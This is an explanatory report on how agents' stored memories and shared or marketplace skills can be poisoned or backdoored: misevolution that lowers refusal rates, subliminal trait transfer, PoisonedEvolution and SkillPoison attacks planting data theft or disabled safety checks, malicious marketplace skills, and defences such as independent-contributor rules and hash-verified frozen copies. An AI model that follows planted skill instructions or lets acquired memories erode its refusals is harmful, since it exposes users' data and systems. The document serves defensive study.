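An agent can also weaken its own safeguards through the memories it keeps. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) called this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. Beforehand, the agent refused 99.4% of the harmful coding requests in a standard test. With the saved strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

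The change could be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, a service agent behaved steadily until about the sixtieth. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then adopted the rule that refunds earn good ratings. The rule may have been accurate, but the firm paying the refunds would not have wanted the agent to learn it.

Shao and colleagues also had agents build a tool for a harmless task and then gave them a similar task with a security risk. On average, 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe, because the tool had a flaw or the agent used it without the necessary checks. These failures were mostly careless programming reused in a riskier setting, so they are weak evidence of whether agents are willing to do harm.

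Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still well below the original level.

These results come from 2025 models, and a longer prompt might have caused part of the decline. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. The share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out rose from 17% to 23% on a web browsing test and from 30.1% to 39.0% on household tasks. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rates stayed close to their original levels. GPT-4o's rate on the browsing test was 37% at first, 51% with memories and 38% with the extra text.

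Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to the content of such memories, which record how to get things done but hardly ever when to stop. Some of the change was simply greater competence. In 18% to 39% of the household cases they examined, depending on the model, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it could finish a harmful task it would previously have failed. Storing examples of refusals kept the agents safer but made them less successful at harmless tasks.

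Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, found much less danger in harmless experience. Their agents wrote skills from past tasks, some of which an attacker had supplied, and then handled ordinary requests in a new session. On average, the agents did something harmful in response to 13.1% of these requests, but only 1.5% when all the earlier tasks had been harmless. The two results are compatible, because Zhao and colleagues tested harmful requests and Mao and colleagues tested ordinary ones. Harmless experience seems to make agents more willing to go along with a harmful request without often leading them to do harm unasked. However, in two combinations of agent and learning method that Mao and colleagues studied more closely, the rate was already 16.0% before any malicious task, which fits this explanation less well.

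Each agent used its own experience, and none of the three studies tested passing the memories to another user's agent. But since the text alone caused the decline, copied memories would probably affect a second agent with the same model. Inspecting individual entries would not catch the problem, because each one is sound advice about a harmless task.

### Traits that a reader cannot see

Traits can also spread through text whose meaning is unrelated to them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed or trained a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write nothing but sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls as well. Broad misbehaviour could pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. Unlike the cheating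 in Vaid's experiments, it changes the student's disposition, because training alters the student's weights.

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. In their original summary, Cloud and colleagues wrote that it occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that models not yet trained as assistants did not need to share starting weights, training data or architecture. Where transfer between model families occurs, it can be weak. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a second copy of Qwen named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama model did so in a few percent.

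The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it weakened or vanished when the student's general instructions differed between training and testing. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) tested the usual method, in which a prompt gives the teacher its preference. The method worked clearly on one of four models and failed to transfer a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans.

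A person who reads the numbers will not find the owl, but a computer search may do better. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searched for the instruction that best explained such a set of numbers, and recovered one about a profound love of cats. This could help a developer who wants to train a model on other agents' trajectories. Subliminal learning matters most for shared experience in that case, because agents that only read one another's notes do not change their weights.

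Weckbecker and colleagues showed that a related effect can pass through conversation alone. They tested all 1,000 three-digit numbers on a small Qwen model to find those that made it favour a certain animal. They then told the first agent in a chain of six to love one of these numbers and to spread that love down the chain. The agents discussed the number, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. When the animal was the lion, even the last agent named it about three times as often as an agent that had no conversation.

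Rewording the messages does not remove the influence if the number remains. A reviewer would see an odd enthusiasm for a number but could not tell how it affected the model. The association also differs between models, so a test on a different model could miss it.

This is still a minor practical danger. The researchers chose the numbers and instructed the first agent, so the experiment does not show that such signals arise by accident. Talking about randomly chosen numbers also changed the agents' answers, and by the sixth agent the selected numbers had a clearly larger effect than random ones for only three of ten animals. In a three-agent test of truthfulness, numbers chosen to make the model more or less truthful made an average difference of 0.4 percentage points to the last agent's score. The conversation itself lowered that score by more than four points, whichever kind of number it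 was about.

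## Shared skills distilled from many users' sessions

The library in Google DeepMind's experiment held whole proofs, and each agent chose what to borrow from them. In some systems, a language model now makes that choice for every agent. It reads the records of many users' sessions and writes the lesson it finds into a skill, which the system sends to all the agents. Using an agent adds to those records, so an attacker can try to influence the skill without publishing one or breaking into the store.

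### How SkillClaw turns sessions into skills

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, meant to stop OpenClaw and similar agents from repeating one another's mistakes.

SkillClaw works in a daily cycle. During the day it records each session in full, including the user's request, every tool call, the results and errors, and the final answer. Ma and colleagues keep the intermediate steps because most faults in a skill are procedural. For example, a missing check can make a task fail without leaving a sign in the final answer.

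The system then groups together all the sessions in which an agent used a particular skill, and puts those in which it used none in a separate group. This grouping shows how the same skill performs for different users and tasks. Ma and colleagues call it a "natural ablation", after experiments in which researchers change one part of a system to see what it contributes.

An evolver, a language model agent with permission to edit skills, reads each group and either refines the skill, creates a new one for a recurring procedure, or skips the group if the evidence is too weak. It considers successes and failures together. It should keep whatever worked in the successful sessions and use the failures to identify what to correct.

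Overnight, the system tests each proposed change on relevant tasks from that day's sessions. It runs each task with the old and new versions of the skill in idle users' environments, and a model compares the results for success and stability. If the new version does better, every agent receives it the next day without anyone having to approve it.

The overnight test measures whether tasks succeed. It does not check who supplied the evidence for a change, or whether the new skill also does something the task didn't require. Because the test runs in users' environments, a harmful skill could run on a user's computer before the system accepts it.

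### Six days with eight users

Ma and colleagues simulated a deployment with eight users over six days. They took the tasks from WildClawBench, a set of 60 realistic agent tasks in six categories, and reported results for four of those categories. Qwen3-Max ran the agents, the evolver and the overnight test.

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | When the score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | Day 2 |
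| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | Days 2 and 4 |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | Day 2 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00% | 32.00% | Day 5 |

Most of the useful lessons were mundane. Agents learned to confirm that a file existed before reading it, and to follow a fixed order of steps when summarizing messages from several departments. In a separate test, one round of changes raised the score for saving a report from 28.3% to 100%, because the agents had lacked only details such as where to put the file. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose from 41.1% to 48.0%. Even in the safety category, the accepted changes dealt with failed logins and misplaced folders in Git, a version-control program, so they do not show that agents became better at resisting attacks.

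Two of the increases followed nights when no skill had changed. Repeat tests of the same skills gave higher scores, raising search from 30.00% to 34.55% on Day 4 and safety from 24.00% to 32.00% on Day 5. SkillClaw carries its best result forward, so the reported scores can rise by luck but cannot fall. The Day 2 gains, each of which followed a single accepted change, are better evidence. Ma and colleagues call this a small-scale test.

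The overnight test was fairly strict. Counting each category separately, the evolver proposed new text 19 times, and six of the proposals passed. Ma and colleagues argue that the skills in use therefore cannot get worse over time, but this is true only of what the test measures.

### Why repetition counts as evidence

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, uses a different design. An agent first works through a set of tasks, and the system separates its successes from its failures. One model looks for reusable methods in the successes. Another investigates the failures by inspecting the files and trying possible fixes, and the system discards any failure it cannot explain. Each session yields a proposed edit, and a model merges these edits in stages into one skill.

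The merging model has instructions to prefer common patterns and discard unusual ones. Ni and colleagues reason that a pattern shared by independent edits probably reflects something true of the tasks in general.

The resulting skills were useful to more than one model. Qwen3.5-122B solved 48.33% of a set of unseen spreadsheet tasks with a skill written by people at Anthropic, and 69.83% after Trace2Skill refined it. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B solved 19.00% with no skill and only 9.67% with the original skill, but 30.83% with the larger model's refined version. Some other combinations of skill and task got worse. Still, sharing is worthwhile when lessons carry over between models, though a bad instruction could carry over in the same way.

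Learning only from steps that recur across sessions is good protection against accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that a pointless step has a 1% chance of appearing in any one session. In a batch of 30 independent sessions, it appears at least once 26% of the time, at least twice 3.6% of the time and at least three times 0.3% of the time. A system that learned only from steps it had seen in at least three sessions would ignore nearly all such accidents.

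This calculation assumes that the sessions are independent. An attacker who contributes three sessions can guarantee that the step appears three times. Raising the threshold to ten would require only seven more sessions from the attacker, but the system would lose every legitimate lesson supported by fewer than ten. Making the evolver better at detecting repeated patterns would also make it more likely to pick up the planted step.

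### Poisoned records in a shared pool

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with an attack called PoisonedEvolution. The attacker is an ordinary contributor who can read the current skill but cannot edit it, and who cannot see other users' sessions or the evolver's instructions.

The attack must meet three conditions. First, the poisoned records must get past any filter and reach the evolver. Second, the evolver must attribute the task's success to the planted behaviour rather than dismiss the behaviour as an accident or bad advice. If the system learns from failures, the evolver must instead attribute the failure to the behaviour's absence. Third, the behaviour must survive summarizing and merging and end up in the skill's text. Chen and colleagues regard the second condition as the distinctive obstacle. When the records showed no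 evident link between the behaviour and the outcome, the behaviour reached the skill in only 8 of 25 trials.

The number of poisoned records made a large difference. Chen and colleagues varied it using SkillClaw's evolver and a skill for working with spreadsheets.

| Poisoned records | Records in the batch | Poisoned share | Trials that produced a poisoned skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
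| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

If each record independently had a 20% chance of succeeding against the evolver, two records would succeed 36% of the time and three 49%. The actual rates were 84% and 100%, so the records reinforced one another. The evolver treated a second example as confirmation, although both came from the same attacker.

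The number of poisoned records mattered much more than their share. The attack succeeded 20% of the time with one poisoned record in 30 and 88% of the time with three in 100, although the shares are nearly the same. Collecting more honest sessions is therefore a weak defence if the attacker can still contribute three poisoned ones. All five trials with one poisoned record in 100 failed, but this adds little evidence because it would happen about a third of the time even if the true success rate were still 20%.

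The main experiment used three poisoned records in each batch of 30 and tested six models as the evolver. The four kinds of planted behaviour were sending out confidential data, deleting source files, changing where software comes from and turning off safety checks. The skill contained the planted behaviour in 546 of 600 trials (91%). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-122B included it in every trial, and GPT-5.4 included it in 70 of 100. GPT-5.4 included changes to the software source in only 7 of 25 trials, but instructions to turn off checks in 24 of 25. Advice to skip a check can easily pass for ordinary work advice, as in the certificate note.

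Trace2Skill was harder to poison: attacks succeeded in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). Most of the difference came from instructions to turn off checks, which got through in 28 of 150 trials, compared with 146 of 150 in SkillClaw. In this experiment Trace2Skill learned from failed sessions, so its analyst looked for a missing ability that would have saved the task, and a weaker check seldom fits that description. Looking for missing abilities did not keep out every kind of poison, though. The other three kinds of behaviour succeeded in 341 of 450 trials.

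### Written skills and actual harm

SkillClaw has an optional judge of session quality and an optional verifier that tests new skills before publication, but Chen and colleagues turned both off. Their 91% is therefore the rate at which the evolver wrote poisoned skills, and the share that would have reached users is unknown. In Ma and colleagues' trial, the overnight test accepted 6 of 19 benign changes. If a verifier accepted poisoned changes at the same rate, about 29% of attempts would succeed, and an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 82% chance of at least one success. The real rate could be much lower if the verifier detected the planted behaviour, or higher because a poisoned change that includes a real improvement might pass more often than an average proposal.

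Chen and colleagues also measured only the text of the skills. They used inert targets, such as dummy addresses and temporary folders, and never had an agent carry out the planted instructions. In practice, an agent might never load the skill or might refuse the instruction, or the user's approval settings might block it.

In a test of whether a poisoned skill was still useful for normal work, an agent solved 20 of 100 spreadsheet tasks with the poisoned skill and 18 with no skill. The two-task difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the poisoned skill helped, but the result also gives no sign that users would notice anything wrong.

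Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, did measure what agents later did. Their attacker could only submit tasks, and the victim's own agent produced the records by working on them. When a later task contained the attacker's trigger, agents carried out the planted behaviour 79.6% of the time on average across four skill-learning systems, including Trace2Skill. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.1 percentage points. The experiments differ too much for their figures to be combined, but this result makes it less likely that agents would usually ignore a planted instruction once it was in a skill.

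### Bad lessons from genuine successes

A system could also go wrong even if it accepted only real sessions that had succeeded. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, October 2026) showed how an attacker could use such sessions to turn a habit that works in some cases into a general rule. In one test, agents judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. Comparing the words is enough for some pairs, but not for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". After Trace2Skill learned from successful sessions chosen by the attacker, accuracy fell from 78.57% to 3.81%.

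In this test, 95.71% of previously correct answers became wrong in the intended way. This is the paper's headline figure and the highest of its six main results. The lowest was 17.86%, for the same task on a system called AutoSkill.

This attacker had more control than the one in PoisonedEvolution. Zhang and colleagues built each skill from 15 records that the attacker had chosen, and the attacker could attach an explanation of the success to each. The explanations seem to have mattered, since accuracy in a language test on AutoSkill was 24% after the full attack but 96% after the attack without explanations. A system that ignored contributors' explanations and interpreted the records itself might resist this attack better.

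Zhang and colleagues also tried PoisonedEvolution nine times on Trace2Skill, and it never produced the complete target behaviour. If each attempt had the 61.5% chance of success that Chen and colleagues found, all nine would fail about once in 5,000 times. Differences in the models, target behaviours or scoring are therefore a more likely explanation than luck. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, their own adaptation of PoisonedEvolution made 93.55% of previously correct answers wrong on the sentence task with Trace2Skill, but only 10.71% on a programming task. The attack is possible, but its success rate varies so much with the setting that neither 91% nor 61.5% should be taken as typical.

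### Requiring independent contributors

Chen and colleagues propose checking who supports a pattern before it becomes part of a skill. In their pilot, support had to come from at least three users and three separate clusters of sessions. The rule also rejected patterns for which one contributor supplied most of the evidence, and counted very similar wording against a pattern. They tested it on 25 poisoned changes, each from a single source. All 25 had entered the skill without the rule, and the rule blocked all of them.

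The rule also accepted a legitimate change supported by five varied sessions. One such case is almost no evidence of how many honest lessons the rule would block, and in a small community the number could be large. Suppose each user has a 20% chance of meeting a problem during the week. At least three users would meet it only about 20% of the time in a group of eight, the size of the SkillClaw trial, but almost always in a group of 50. The rule also suits some lessons better than others. A user can wait for a better way to format a table, but a warning such as Doug's, about somebody probing several agents, may be most useful while only one or two agents have noticed.

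Sybil identities are the main weakness. An attacker who needs three poisoned records can send one from each of three accounts and vary the wording, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated accounts may imitate independent users. The protection depends on how hard it is to get another account. In a company where every account belongs to a known employee, the attacker would need three people or three break-ins. On an open platform, extra accounts may be free, and one operation on Moltbook used 136 names.

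The pilot also relied on knowing in advance which sessions belonged together. Bara's attempt to group reports automatically showed that this is difficult to work out from the text.

Even honest accounts can give a false impression of independence. In Lin and colleagues' attack, the sessions come from the victim's own agent, so the rule would have to count the people who supplied the tasks. In SkillPoison, the attacker selects from genuine successes, which could come from many unconnected users. A signature on the finished skill would not expose either attack, because it would correctly show that the evolver wrote the skill.

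### Sharing edits instead of sessions

Applying any rule about contributors requires information about their sessions, which may contain private documents or messages. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids collecting the sessions. Each user's agent turns its own sessions into proposed edits to its skills and uploads only the edits. An agent on the server compares the edits and writes a separate skill library for each user.

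When three agents running the same model shared edits, their average success rate was 45.8%, compared with 37.4% for agents that learned alone. But when the agents used different models, Kimi K2.5's score on one set of auditing tasks fell from 75% to 50%, a loss of two tasks out of eight. In a comparison on five types of task, separate libraries outperformed giving everyone the same skill by 9.8 to 12.2 percentage points. Sending one skill to every agent may therefore be a poor choice even when nobody is attacking the system.

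Keeping sessions private makes poisoned edits harder to judge. The server can identify which user sent an edit, but it has no access to the session and relies on that user's agent to report whether the task succeeded. An attacker who controls the agent can propose the desired lesson directly instead of having to lead an evolver towards it, although the server's agent may still reject it. Yang and colleagues assume all participants are trustworthy and leave malicious edits to future work.

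The form of an edit affects whether anyone can trace it. *FedSkillGit* (2026) criticises systems in which each user uploads a complete revised skill, because the server "cannot meaningfully attribute" one user's contribution within it. In FedSkillGit, users instead submit a limited number of changes to named rules, which should make it easier to count a rule's contributors or find everything one contributor changed.

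### A skill that produces its own evidence

A complete record of contributors could still be misleading once a poisoned skill was in use. Honest users' agents would follow the skill and complete their tasks, and their sessions would go back into the pool as new evidence. If half of the sessions using the skill included the planted step (another invented figure), a batch of 30 would contain about 15 examples of it, compared with the three the attacker had to supply. The new examples would come from real people doing different work, so they would count as good support under the rule about independent contributors. SkillClaw's evolver might even protect the step, because it is meant to preserve whatever worked in successful sessions.

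Chen and colleagues describe this danger but stopped their experiments after one round of learning. The closest measurement comes from a different system, studied in *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents write new tools by imitating those in a shared library. The researchers planted harmful tools, let the agents add their own copies, and then removed the originals. The library was still infected after five rounds with three of the six models, while the infection died out with the other three. The worst case was Qwen3, which added a new harmful tool in 68% of tasks in the fifth round.

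Gemma 4 was less likely than DeepSeek-V4-Pro to copy harmful code from the tools it found (60.0% against 66.7%), but its infection persisted because its tools were more general and kept turning up in searches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's copies were useful for only a narrow range of tasks, so later agents seldom found them. Narrow usefulness would limit the spread less in SkillClaw, which sends the same updated skills to every agent.

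Wu and colleagues suggest keeping tools written by agents out of the searchable library until a curator approves them. This would stop copies from spreading further, but it would not prevent the first infection. Chen and colleagues suggest recording which version of a skill influenced each session, so the system can tell new evidence from behaviour the skill caused. They also propose testing agents on tasks without the new skill. If agents succeeded 80% of the time both with and without a planted step, for example, the step would have contributed nothing, even if many successful sessions contained it.

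Such a test could also lead the system to remove safeguards if task success were its only measure. A certificate check makes no difference to most downloads, because most servers are genuine. It would therefore look as useless as the planted step, so a person would need to review any proposal to delete a safety check.

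## Public skill marketplaces and the use of frozen copies

An attacker can publish a finished skill directly on a public marketplace, whereas getting an instruction into SkillClaw's shared skills requires leading an evolver to write it. ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, and skills.sh, owned by the cloud company Vercel, let users install skills from strangers. An agent then follows those skills with its user's permissions.

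Attackers took advantage of this early. *From Automation to Infection* (VirusTotal, 2026), published on 2 February, describes hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had detected within a few days. The skills were presented as helpful automation but installed back doors, remote-control tools and programs that steal data. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, many contained no malicious code but included instructions for the agent to download and run a file from elsewhere. OpenClaw responded by partnering with VirusTotal. Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) gave a later count in November.

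### How common malicious skills are

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that 6,637 of the 35,878 skills submitted to the company were malicious. That share, 18.5%, is the highest published. In 62% of the malicious skills, the harmful part was an instruction in ordinary language, so a scanner that looked only for malicious code would have missed them.

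"Malicious" here means that VirusTotal's automated analysis flagged the skill. The flagged skills include ones that steal data or install other software, but also one that told the agent to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero regardless of the real figure. A few were harmless demonstrations, such as opening the computer's calculator. The sample contains only skills that somebody submitted for scanning, and people may be more likely to submit a skill they already suspect, so the 18.5% is not an estimate for marketplaces as a whole.

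The security company ESET found a much lower share among the roughly 900,000 skills it examined in public repositories, according to Palmer (2026), *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*. During the first half of 2026, the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious from about 10,000 to over 25,000. Some of that increase may reflect growth in the marketplaces or better detection. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, cites a count by the security company Snyk and another that confirmed 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000. One attacker was responsible for more than half of the 157.

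| Count | Skills examined | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 35,878 submitted for scanning | Flagged as malicious | 18.5% |
| Snyk, cited by Trent | Not given | At least one critical problem, including exposed passwords or keys | 13.4% |
| ESET, reported by Palmer | About 900,000 in public repositories | Suspicious | About 2.8% |
| ESET, reported by Palmer | About 900,000 in public repositories | Blocked as malicious | About 0.3% |
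| Analysis cited by Trent | Nearly 100,000 | Confirmed malicious | About 0.2% |

The highest share of malicious skills is more than a hundred times the lowest, mostly because the counts use different samples and definitions. The share affects how often a scanner's alarms are correct. If a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, then at ESET's share, 3,000 skills would include ten malicious ones. The scanner would catch nine of them and also flag 299 harmless skills, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. At VirusTotal's share, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct.

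In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran NVIDIA's open-source scanner on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. The scanner produced 276 warnings rated high or critical. Alfred and Bob read all of them and found nothing malicious. Seven warnings were accurate but described known or outdated settings, and the other 269 were false alarms. Some false alarms came from skills that quoted an attack to tell the agent to ignore it. The scanner also blocked nine of ten malicious skills they had written as a test, so it was useful, but only to someone willing to read many false alarms.

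### A harmless skill with a changeable link

Even a correct scan of a skill cannot show what the skill will do later. The security firm AIR ran a test in June 2026 to demonstrate this. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the test from AIR's report and public records on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR wrote a skill that interviewed users about their brand and then generated a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill instructed the agent to set up Stitch by following documentation at a linked address, without bothering the user. The address appeared to belong to Stitch, but AIR owned it and could change the page at any time.

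Hoppe points out that an honest author could have written almost all of this. A new tool changes often, so it makes sense to send an agent to the latest documentation, and most users would rather not deal with installation. Only the address was wrong, and neither a user nor an agent would notice without knowing where Google kept the real documentation.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR got the skill into a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked it as safe. AIR then changed the page the skill linked to. The new instructions were deliberately harmless and collected only the user's e-mail address. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts.

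The scanners reviewed the skill along with the page it linked to, but agents who used the skill later followed whatever version of the page was live by then. The review did not cover any changes made in between. Programmers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use". Ash's link to an editable constitution had the same weakness.

A more thorough scan of the page would not have helped, because the page was harmless at the time. If scanners instead warned about every skill that takes instructions from an outside address, users would soon ignore the warnings, since many of these skills are probably legitimate. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR's researchers found more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations in total, that take instructions from unverified outside sources.

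### How far to trust AIR's figure

AIR has a commercial interest in the result of its test, which publicized a danger that its own product is meant to address. The company sells a firewall that checks skills and plugins for malicious instructions and excessive permissions, according to *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026).

Hoppe could confirm part of the story independently. The GitHub records contain the skill, the request to add it to a shared collection and the review it went through. They do not show how many agents ran it, so the figure of 26,000 comes only from AIR. In September, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* made a stronger claim about the test, saying that the firm "seized control of over 26,000 agents". But the test showed only that agents would follow instructions on a page AIR controlled and hand over an e-mail address. Some of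 them might have refused a more damaging instruction, or stopped to ask the user for approval.

The mechanism is convincing even if the count is too high, because the skill relied on an external page that could change after review. Constantin notes that Anthropic's documentation already warned users about skills with external links. That warning is sound, but it leaves the checking to users, and AIR had written the skill so that they would notice nothing wrong. Hoppe found the file still online in September, and anyone who installed it then was relying on AIR not to change the page again.

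### Clones that turned malicious

In AIR's test, only the page linked from the skill changed, but Zenity Labs, the research arm of another security company, found criminals changing the skills themselves. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes how they copied existing skills on skills.sh and published the copies under similar names. The copies did nothing malicious at first. Once the copies had enough installs, the attackers added instructions to gather passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services and databases, and send them out.

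One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but Zenity could not say how many people had lost anything. One user can install a skill several times, and the total presumably also includes installs from before the skills became malicious. Those earlier users were in danger only if their copy was later updated or they installed it again.

The attackers had in effect earned trust by behaving well for a while. This strategy works better when a marketplace ranks skills by installs, or when users are reassured by a high install count. Zenity also found hundreds of empty skill names that it believes somebody had reserved for future attacks.

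Like AIR, Zenity (2026) announced its findings together with a product, AI Total. This free service runs a skill in a closed environment and observes what it does. The company says one malicious skill with over 250,000 installs had gone undetected for months. Running a skill can expose behaviour that a scan of its text would miss, but the result applies only to the version that was run.

An attacker can also take over a skill that already has users. AIR reports that somebody gained control of the repositories behind 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents. The users had chosen honest authors, so a background check at installation would have reassured them.

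### What a frozen copy has to include

All these cases depend on a live reference. Red Hat (2026) explains what such references can lead to in plugins for the coding agent Claude Code. A user who reinstalls a plugin gets the author's current version, and no program compares it with an earlier one. The plugin has all the user's permissions. A skill in it may run a command, which may call a script, which may contact an outside server. The user agreed only to the installation, not to each of these steps.

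To replace a live reference with a snapshot import, the receiver first copies the skill and everything the agent would read or run when following it, including scripts, linked pages and the exact versions of any packages. Copying only the main file of AIR's skill would have kept the link, and the linked content could still have changed later.

A reviewer should then read the copy's raw files, as the agent will, because a web page or editor may not display all of the text. VirusTotal found that 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills it studied (1.4%) hid their instructions from a person viewing them normally. In most of the others, a reviewer who read everything could have seen the harmful instruction, although it might have looked routine.

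After the review, the receiver records a hash h of the whole package. Whenever an agent is about to load a package x, a program calculates its hash H(x) and allows the load only if

H(x) = h

With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different package with the same hash. An ordinary program should compare the package's hash with the recorded one, because text in the package could persuade a language model to skip the check. When the source publishes a new version, the receiver reviews how it differs from the frozen copy and records a new hash only after accepting the changes.

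Alfred and Bob took similar care with the scanner, which was also somebody else's software. They copied it at one fixed version, read the files that controlled its installation, and installed only the dependencies it listed. They then ran it with no network connection and no access to their keys. Cutting off the network adds protection to a frozen copy, because a link that the reviewer overlooked will fail instead of fetching something new.

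Some skills cannot be used entirely as frozen copies. A receiver can copy the documentation for a design tool, but the tool itself runs on Google's computers and its replies are new each time. The tool remains a live reference, so the receiver has to limit what the agent may do after reading a reply. For example, the agent could be allowed to put the result on a draft web page but not to install software.

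### One bad change under two arrangements

Suppose 1,000 agents each use a skill once a day. The source turns bad on day 40, and on day 50 somebody discovers this and the marketplace removes the skill. If the agents use a live reference, they all follow the bad version for ten days, which makes 10,000 harmful uses. If they use a copy frozen before day 40, they would avoid all of these.

Now suppose each agent's owner keeps a frozen copy and reviews new versions every 30 days, with different owners doing so on different dates. About a third of them will have a review due during the ten bad days. If a reviewer misses the bad change one time in five, the number of agents that receive it is

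1,000 × (10/30) × 0.2 ≈ 67

More generally, if the bad version is available for D days, owners review every R days, and a reviewer misses the change with probability m, then the share of agents affected is mD/R for D ≤ R.

The 67 agents are worse off in one respect, because their copies stay bad after the source is removed. If the owners notice only at their next review, 30 days after the last one, the agents will have used the bad version about 2,000 times. If a recall reaches the agents on day 50, they will have had the bad version for five days on average.

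| Arrangement | Agents affected | Harmful uses |
|---|---|---|
| Live reference | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Frozen copy without a recall | 67 | About 2,000 |
| Frozen copy with a recall on day 50 | 67 | About 330 |

These averages assume that owners review separately. If they all rely on a single reviewer, there is a 6.7% chance that all 1,000 agents receive the bad version and a 93.3% chance that none do. Sharing a reviewer saves a great deal of work and may let owners afford a better one, but it concentrates the risk.

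The advantage of frozen copies also shrinks when a bad version stays up for a long time, as Zenity says one did for months. Over 90 days, each owner would see the change in three reviews. If reviewers judged it afresh each time, with a 20% chance of accepting it at each review, the chance of accepting it at least once would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Keeping a record of rejected changes would hold that chance at 20%. The quality of the review therefore matters more than its timing when a bad version stays up this long.

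### Missed fixes and old advice

A frozen copy delays good changes as well as bad ones. If the source had instead repaired a security flaw on day 40, agents with a live reference would have received the repair at once. Agents with frozen copies would have waited 15 days on average and used the flawed version about 15,000 times in total. Reviewing every ten days would cut the average wait to five days, but in the earlier example it would also raise the number of agents affected by the bad change from 67 to 200.

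Whether a frozen copy is safer than automatic updates therefore depends on how often the source publishes urgent repairs and how often it starts publishing harmful updates. A skill for formatting reports rarely needs an urgent repair, so its owner loses little by waiting for the next review. For a skill that handles passwords or connects to a fast-changing service, someone should read security notices as they come out and move the review forward when necessary. An update labeled urgent still needs a review, because an attacker can give a malicious update the same label.

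Advice can also go out of date while its text stays the same. Four of the seven accurate warnings in Alfred and Bob's scan pointed to two of their own older skills, which still told agents to read a credentials file directly. The pair had since adopted a different method, but nobody had updated these skills. A hash check would have passed both, because the files had not changed. A frozen copy therefore needs an expiry date or a regular review even when its source publishes nothing new.

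Hoppe prefers that people protect themselves by writing their own skills. They then don't have to trust an unknown author, and writing a short skill may well take less time than carefully reviewing one. But skills people write themselves can still become outdated, as Alfred and Bob's did, and a company that used only its own skills would have to rediscover what others had already learned.

### Pinned versions that no program verified

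Many marketplaces and companies use a lighter form of snapshot called pinning. They record the identifier of the plugin version they have reviewed instead of keeping their own copy, and the agent fetches that version from the author's repository. The identifier is a hash of the contents, so a correct check would expose any substitution.

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that four widely used coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that they had received it. AIR called the flaw Plugin4Shell. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code while the agent recorded a successful installation of the reviewed version. Trent adds that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so a plugin already in use could change without any action by the user.

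AIR reported the flaw to the developers in June. According to Trent, Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings, and Google deprecated Gemini CLI and directed users to another product.

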